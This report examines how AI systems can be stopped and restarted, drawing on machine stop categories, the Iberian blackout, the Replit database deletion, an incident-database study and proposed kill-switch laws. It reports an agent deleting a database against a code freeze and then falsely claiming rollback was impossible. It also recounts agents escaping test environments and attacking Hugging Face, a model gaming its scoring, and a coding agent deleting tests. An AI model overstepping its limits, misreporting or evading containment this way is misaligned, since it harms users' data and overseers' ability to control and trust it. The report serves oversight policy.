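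Shutting down the internet would cut the copies off from one another and from new targets. Governments could cut undersea cables or interfere with the routing system, which directs data between networks. 112.ua's *How to Stop a Rampant AI* lists such interference as an option. But thousands of organisations run the internet's networks, and data can usually take another route when one fails. Egypt's government cut off most of the country in 2011, but doing the same everywhere would require almost every government and network operator to cooperate. Banking, medical care and much of the response to the AI would also stop working. The shutdown would only delay the spread, because the copies would keep running on the machines they already occupied and could resume spreading when the connection returned.

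The third option is to release another AI system to hunt down the rogue one. It would have to find every copy, break into the computers running them and delete them without doing too much damage. Police were able to delete Emotet from infected machines because they already controlled its servers. A hunter would have no such advantage against an AI that was defending itself. The two could end up fighting over computers that people need. The hunter could also go wrong in the same way as its target, leaving people with two AI systems to stop across the internet.

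Vermeer calls his analysis preliminary. According to Deep News, he found none of the three options reliable because their effects are uncertain, their side effects are severe and the practical obstacles are large. The 1962 explosion and Egypt's shutdown show that parts of the first two are possible, but neither event targeted an AI system. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* reports his concern that people propose such "wild options" as if they were workable.

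## Safe states and restarting after a stop

So many services depend on the internet that shutting it down to stop an AI system would hurt people. Smaller stops can do harm too. A machine that stops halfway through a task may be more dangerous than one that finishes it, and a sudden stop can make other systems fail.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The definitions below follow Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, and the last column follows wenglor's *Stop Category*.

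| Category | What happens | Power afterwards | Allowed in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power goes off | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The machine stops under control | On | No |

A motor without power can't guide or brake a moving part, so cutting the power at once may not be the safest way to stop a machine. In a category 0 stop, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path until it stands still, which is safer for anyone beside it.

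A controlled stop requires a working controller, so Universal Robots uses a category 0 stop when the safety-related parts of the control system are faulty. JVL's *Emergency stop considerations* notes that the choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on a risk assessment of the machine.

Some systems need power to stay safe long after they stop. A nuclear reactor's control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, so the reactor's safe state has to include working cooling. A reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat still produces about 30 MW an hour after shutdown, enough to boil away roughly 40 tonnes of water an hour. At Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when an earthquake struck, but the tsunami that followed knocked out the power for their cooling, and three cores melted.

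### The Iberian blackout

A stop that protects one machine can endanger others. On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost electricity, partly because power plants disconnected to protect themselves. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its briefing on their findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), attributes the blackout to a combination of causes.

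The main problem in the Iberian blackout was high voltage. Lightly loaded power lines push the voltage up, and many plants helped to hold it down by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that when a plant disconnects, the voltage rises because the grid loses that absorption and its lines carry less power. Plants also disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, so each disconnection can cause the next.

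The times below come from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Two bouts of oscillation; the operators' countermeasures calmed them but raised the voltage |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz disconnected 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in several regions disconnected another 928 MW |
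| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnected and the grid collapsed |

A simplified example shows why such a cascade doesn't stop by itself. Ten plants disconnect at 435, 436, 437 kilovolts (kV) and so on, one at each voltage, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 1.2 kV. When the voltage reaches 435 kV, the first plant disconnects and raises it to 436.2 kV, which disconnects the second, and this continues until all ten have disconnected. If each disconnection raised the voltage by only 0.8 kV, the cascade would end after the first plant.

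Spain's rules left very little margin between normal operation and disconnection. The main grid could run at up to 435 kV, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants were set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said the disconnections that started the collapse were incorrect. According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026), the panel found that at least ten disconnections did not meet the requirements, but it could not establish the cause of most of the early ones. The operator also had an interest in blaming the plants, because much of its own equipment for lowering the voltage was idle. Staff had to switch it on by hand and ran out of time.

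The grid's last defence was another automatic breaker, which disconnects customers when there is too little generation. It worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which two Spanish power companies paid for, adds that such schemes can make high voltage worse. Disconnecting customers leaves the lines carrying less power, which tends to raise the voltage.

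### When many breakers trip together

Circuit breakers for AI services could cause a similar cascade. Suppose five providers can each handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receive 850, and each has a breaker that shuts down its service above 1,000. One breaker trips falsely, and the customers' programs switch to the other four providers. Each of those now receives about 1,060 requests a second and shuts down too, even though their breakers worked as designed.

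At a normal load of 750 requests, the other four would have received about 940 each and kept running. Spare capacity therefore helps, and so does a milder response. A provider that rejected only the 60 excess requests could keep serving the other 1,000.

The panel wanted grid operators to check the plants' protection settings against the needs of the whole grid, and plants to stay connected through brief voltage spikes. It did not recommend removing the protection, since high voltage can damage equipment. It also recommended a check after every unexpected disconnection, even on an ordinary day. AI companies could likewise check every false trip, which may reveal a badly set limit before many breakers trip at once.

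### What a stopped agent leaves unfinished

The European Union's AI Act requires that people can stop high-risk AI systems "in a safe state", but Perez points out that the Act does not define the term. For an AI agent, which state is safe depends on what it was doing when it was stopped.

A payment instruction the agent has already sent may still go through, like the queued refund emails in the earlier example. Gulf News advises checking whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop.

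Stopping an agent partway through a change can do more harm than letting it finish. Suppose an agent moves $500 between two accounts by subtracting it from one and then adding it to the other. If someone stops the agent between those steps, the $500 is missing from both. A database can prevent this by treating the steps as one transaction, so that either both take effect or neither does, but a single transaction rarely covers systems that belong to different companies.

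The agent may also stop before it learns whether an action succeeded. If it sends a payment and stops before the bank replies, it may pay again after a restart. Giving each payment a unique number lets the bank recognise and reject the duplicate.

Ending an agent's program at once resembles a category 0 stop. For a category 1 stop, a separate program could block new actions, give the current database change ten seconds to finish, and then cut off the agent. The agent shouldn't control this process if it may be misbehaving. Pausing an agent but leaving its credentials active resembles a category 2 stop, and is a poor emergency stop because the agent can still act if the pause fails.

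People may depend on the agent. Suppose it answers 5,000 customers a day and the company's 20 employees can each answer 60. If the agent stops, the employees can help only 1,200 a day, so the company needs to decide in advance which customers to help first. It could also fall back on an earlier model or a simple program with fixed answers, but an earlier model may have the same fault, and a fallback that nobody has used for a year may no longer work.

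### Undoing what the agent did

Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state. Its main drawback is that it also removes good changes made since then. Suppose a shop saves a copy of its database every midnight, and an agent deletes the database at 3 p.m., after 600 new orders. Restoring the midnight copy loses all 600. If the shop also keeps a log of every change, staff can restore the copy and replay the log up to just before the deletion.

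Rollback doesn't undo an agent's actions in other companies' systems. If an agent paid a bill at noon and staff restore the database from the previous midnight's backup, the database shows the bill as unpaid and the shop may pay it twice. People need to offset these outside actions with new ones, called compensating actions.

| What the agent did | What people can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
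| Changed files that have a saved copy | Roll back | Loss of later work |
| Paid the wrong supplier | Ask for a refund | A loss if the supplier refuses |
| Emailed a wrong price | Send a correction | Purchases customers have already made |
| Published a password | Replace the password | Damage done before the replacement |
| Published a medical record | Delete the page | Copies that strangers made |

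Nobody can make a published medical record private again, so the agent should need a person's approval before publishing one. A delay can make some other actions reversible. If the email service holds every message for ten minutes, staff who stop the agent within that time can delete the messages before they are sent.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from written requests. Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code, but it erased records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The freeze evidently did not block the agent's access to the database.

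The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to his posts in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*. Replit had already stated in its instructions that a rollback also reverses database changes, as The Stack pointed out.

Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both accounts may describe the same event, since the rollback was a feature of Replit's service.

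If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. After an incident, staff should check the backups themselves instead of asking the agent what it destroyed. They should also practise restoring from backups before an incident, to find out whether it works.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

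### What a restart rule needs

Recovering the data did not make it safe to let the agent continue, because it could have deleted the database again. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each day of meeting the conditions that made it fail. If its operator restarts it without changing anything, the chance of another failure within 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

Some failures return much sooner. OpenAI's agents escaped again within two days of the company rebuilding its server in July 2026.

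The operator should identify and fix the cause before restarting. An American government order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The company trained a filter to block the method of bypassing its safeguards that the government had cited, then restored access in stages, ending with the worldwide return of one model, Fable 5, on 1 July. Perez considers this a structured reopening and finds almost no provision for one in laws on stopping AI. A filter for one known method may miss others, so such a fix needs monitoring afterwards.

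A full investigation can take longer than a service can stay down. The panel on the Iberian blackout reported almost 11 months later, but Spain needed its electricity back that day. In that case, the operator should at least change the conditions enough to prevent the same harm. For example, an agent that deleted records for unknown reasons could be restarted with read-only access to them.

The operator also has to remove any access the agent left behind, such as extra accounts, copied passwords and scheduled jobs. The operator must then check the work that piled up during the stop. Otherwise, an agent that has been off for six hours may start by sending messages or buying goods based on old information.

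The next step is a limited trial, much as a half-open circuit breaker lets one call through and an exchange holds an auction before normal trading resumes. A short trial can easily miss a rare fault. If the fault appears in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, a trial of 100 tasks has about a 10% chance of revealing it, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 tasks. Recreating the situation that caused the failure is quicker. An agent that recognises the trial may behave better during it, so operators should relax its limits gradually.

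Restarting a grid also begins on a small scale. Spanish engineers tried to restart several areas separately before joining them. Attempts failed in Galicia, Andalusia and elsewhere, and those areas had to draw power from their neighbours. Spain's main grid was fully running again at about 4 a.m., more than 15 hours after a collapse that took about 90 seconds. Failed telephone systems and generators that were hard to start slowed the work. The panel recommended realistic restart tests every three years, and at least 24 hours of backup communications that do not depend on public networks.

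A named person has to decide when the system may run again. Gulf News recommends settling this before an incident, because technical staff know how to disconnect a system while business and risk staff know what an interruption would affect. The person should hear from both groups but should not be the manager whose sales suffer during the stoppage. A deputy is also necessary, because a service that people depend on could otherwise stay off after a false trip while the only person who can approve its restart is unavailable.

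## Who may order a stop, and what happens when no one does

A company can name the person who decides when its AI system stops and restarts. But people outside the company who are harmed by the system need someone with the legal power to order a stop, and very few laws give anyone that power.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez studied this question using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses that a nonprofit organisation maintains. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 of them to develop his questions, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer the questions separately for the other 1,400:

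1. Was the AI system central to the harm?
2. What, if anything, stopped the system?
3. Could something have stopped it, and if so, what was missing?

Perez excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. He counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. For example, in 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the harm was already over, so the incident counts as one in which nothing stopped the system.

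| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company or other private organisation withdrew it | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 | 24% |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Built-in cutoffs were the rarest kind of stop. More often an institution intervened, as when the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two fatal crashes.

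The 80% figure probably overstates the share of AI systems that go wrong and are never stopped, because successful stops are less likely to be reported. Suppose 1,000 systems go wrong and their operators stop 900 of them before anyone is hurt, without reporting it. If the other 100 enter the database and nobody stopped 80 of those, the unstopped share is 80% in the database but 8% among all 1,000 systems.

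The coding is also uncertain. The two models gave the same answer to the first question in 91% of incidents, to the second in 80%, and to the third in only 60%. Some of this agreement is luck, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ was 0.46 for the second question, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement. It was 0.32 for the third. Perez settled the disagreements by rules he had set in advance, and decided the cases involving autonomous systems or physical harm himself. Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen mostly from the harder ones, and changed 5.

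### Missing authority or missing means

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had put one in place. Perez sorted these by whether legal authority or technical capacity was missing.

| Kind of case | Authority missing | Technical capacity missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By harm** | | | |
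| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By autonomy** | | | |
| Not autonomous | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Acts over several steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 | 14% |

American courts used COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, in bail and sentencing decisions for years, although researchers had documented its inaccuracy and racial bias. Switching it off would have been easy, but the courts that heard challenges to it did not order that, and no other institution had been set up to suspend it. By contrast, nobody could have ordered a stop in time when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer in 2016, killing the car's driver. The car's cameras had not distinguished the trailer from the bright sky.

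Authority was missing in 506 of the 632 cases, but that total depends heavily on one coding decision. Perez classed deepfakes and similar content on online platforms as legal gaps because victims lacked a remedy that worked across borders. He acknowledges that reliable screening of such content isn't technically possible either, so another researcher could have classed many of these cases as technical gaps.

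The result for autonomous systems is based on 35 incidents. In 30 of them, people lacked the technical capacity to stop the system. Of those 30, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and 6 involved software agents. The study is good evidence that people often lack the means to stop a self-driving car in time, but weak evidence about AI agents that run code or send messages.

### What existing laws require

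Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding stop requirements in seven: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, a Vietnamese law and a Californian one. Thirteen of the 40 are similar American state laws on companion chatbots. Counting those as one would make it seven out of 28, which is still only a quarter.

Only three of the seven provide for stopping a system while it runs. Among the other four, the Californian law requires a company to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else. None of the seven covers the servers, chips or power supply, or sets out who may restart a system or on what evidence.

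Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a stop button or something similar. The provider, which puts the system on the market, must build it in. Under Article 26(5), the deployer, which uses the system, must suspend use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may be dangerous. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. According to The National Law Review, an amendment has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

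No public authority may operate an AI system's stop button itself. National regulators can have a system withdrawn or recalled, but a company whose system breaks the rules may first get up to 15 working days to act. The European Commission can also order a general-purpose model off the market, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duty to provide a stop can also move to an organization that can't carry it out. If a hospital puts its own name on a high-risk diagnostic system, the hospital becomes the provider. The company that runs the underlying model must help the hospital show that the system meets the Act's requirements, but the Act does not clearly oblige that company to help stop the system.

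In Korea, Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the demand must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could demand a shutdown from a company that hasn't built one. The article also doesn't specify which agency acts if several could. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how the shutdown might work.

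Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, comes closest to fully assigning responsibility. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies can also order a suspension.

**The United States.** No federal law specifically provides for stopping an AI system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report certain dangerous incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. If people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives that authority the power to stop the model.

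### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government has nevertheless forced a company to withdraw an AI model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use, but it had filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

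Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

The government justified the order by citing a demonstrated method of bypassing the filters. It did not publish the order, state its legal basis or disclose a specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

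Outsiders can't tell whether this was a false trip, because the government never published its evidence. But the order was poorly suited to the danger it cited. Export controls restrict who may have a technology, but an American could have used the bypass as easily as a foreigner.

The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June, and Fable returned worldwide with its new filter on 1 July, 19 days after the order. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 that June at the government's request, though it protested. The government made that request under voluntary agreements, whereas it had issued the order under export law.

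### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies have also written tripwires into their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" level for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches it, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the standard for that level.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The tripwire led to tighter security but did not halt development as a whole, and OpenAI itself judged whether its safeguards were good enough.

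Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The July version of the policy commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment as needed in two of three scenarios, which differ in what its competitors are doing. The reasoning is that a pause by one company achieves little if a less careful rival carries on. But making a pause depend on competitors also weakens the tripwire when competition is fiercest, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

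Neither policy covers how to stop a model that is already running. Google DeepMind's policy doesn't either, since its only response to an unacceptable risk is to withhold a model before release.

Companies sometimes pause without a law requiring it. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause, covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Press Trust of India attributed this pause to the model that reached the internet on 20 September, while other news reports linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which leaves the decision entirely to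 OpenAI.

A company may also keep its pauses secret. In February, Anthropic undid part of a model's training after finding that the model was gaming its scoring, and in April it froze some of its training environments. It disclosed neither until August. Other companies might have checked their own models for the same problem if they had known sooner.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give the American government a power designed for AI. The draft that its sponsor, Ted Lieu, published applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

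Such a company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these, or another proportionate measure, after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Two of the bill's triggers could apply sooner than the two mentioned earlier, sabotage of a shutdown instruction and large-scale death or damage. One is a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The other is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

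The last trigger is so broad that the government could in principle step in over trivial incidents, though its order would have to be proportionate. For example, an agent that deletes a test it was told to fix might be pursuing an unintended goal, and coding agents do things like this fairly often.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then have to verify that confirmation. This check is the strongest part of the bill, because a company could not declare a shutdown complete on its word alone.

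The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before anyone reviewed it, and the first reviewer would be the official who had issued it. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

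Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaking the emergency rules. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue could owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so it could pay even the higher fine and keep operating.

### Testing the bill on the events of 2026

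*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face attack and the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos, but the bill doesn't fit either case well.

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would cover such an incident. It arguably would, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied. Congress could settle this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects computers outside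 the test.

Most of the agents also ran on an unreleased research model. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to others, which would exclude that model. The bill could also be read more broadly, because OpenAI sells other models that would bring the company under it.

Even if the bill had applied, the government could not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had locked them out. The bill would also give companies 15 days to report an incident. If OpenAI became aware of the incident on 20 July, its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after the company shut down the last known copy of the main model. An earlier order could still have helped with that shutdown, since government inspectors might have found the copy that OpenAI's staff overlooked.

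The bill would probably not have authorised the June order against Anthropic either. The government feared that people would misuse the models, but a method of bypassing filters is not one of the four triggers. Brad Carson, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe. But under the published draft, the government could issue an emergency order only after an incident had occurred, though companies might have to prepare graduated responses to a credible risk.

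### Arguments over a government off switch

Supporters of a kill-switch requirement argue that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Some also see a kill switch as an alternative to slowing AI development. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, Republican congressman Brett Guthrie said that a global pause would be hard to enforce and could leave the United States behind China, but he backed requiring a way to stop a system that goes rogue.

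A clear legal power would also improve on what happened in June, when Anthropic found that the government can already force a company to withdraw a model, with no published grounds or set procedure for appeal. The bill would add rules to that power, but it would not stop officials from using export law again.

The main objection is that a broad requirement would reach harmless systems. Senator Rand Paul raised it against Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, asking whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions (News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Lieu's separate bill would exempt a small medical software company from building a switch, but the company's product could still fail if it relied on a large model that the government shut down. The bill addresses this only partly,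 by having officials consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when they write the rules.

The two bills also differ on who decides when to shut a system down. Kennedy's bill would leave the decision to the companies, which know their systems best and can act fastest. But a company loses money during a shutdown, so it may wait too long. Lieu's bill would let the government overrule a company, although officials would depend largely on that company for evidence. Perez wants regulators and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to see that evidence.

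He also wants emergency powers to cover the companies that run the servers and other infrastructure. Lieu's bill does not expressly cover the servers, chips or power supply, so an order might stop the model but not the programs an agent had already started. However, if more companies had to obey stop orders, there would be more chances to forge one.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Lieu's bill had been in the House Homeland Security Committee since July. He wanted a vote before the session ended on 3 January 2027, after which he would have to introduce it again. His position had improved, because House Democrats had elected him to their fourth-highest post and their party was about to take control of both chambers.

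On 16 September, Kennedy tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Paul blocked it. Paul instead proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a delay.

A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Unlike Lieu's emergency power, this one could be used before an incident, so it could prevent a disaster but would rely more on officials' predictions. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without her Republican co-author.

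AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed a kill switch among the proposals before Congress on 4 December, but found no consensus on which ideas could pass. President Trump had resisted anything that might hold back the industry. Some states were acting on their own. Oregon's governor, for instance, ordered officials in September to develop safeguards for the AI systems the state buys and to consider requiring a kill switch for some of them. A state can write such a requirement into its contracts without waiting for Congress, but the requirement protects only the services the state runs.
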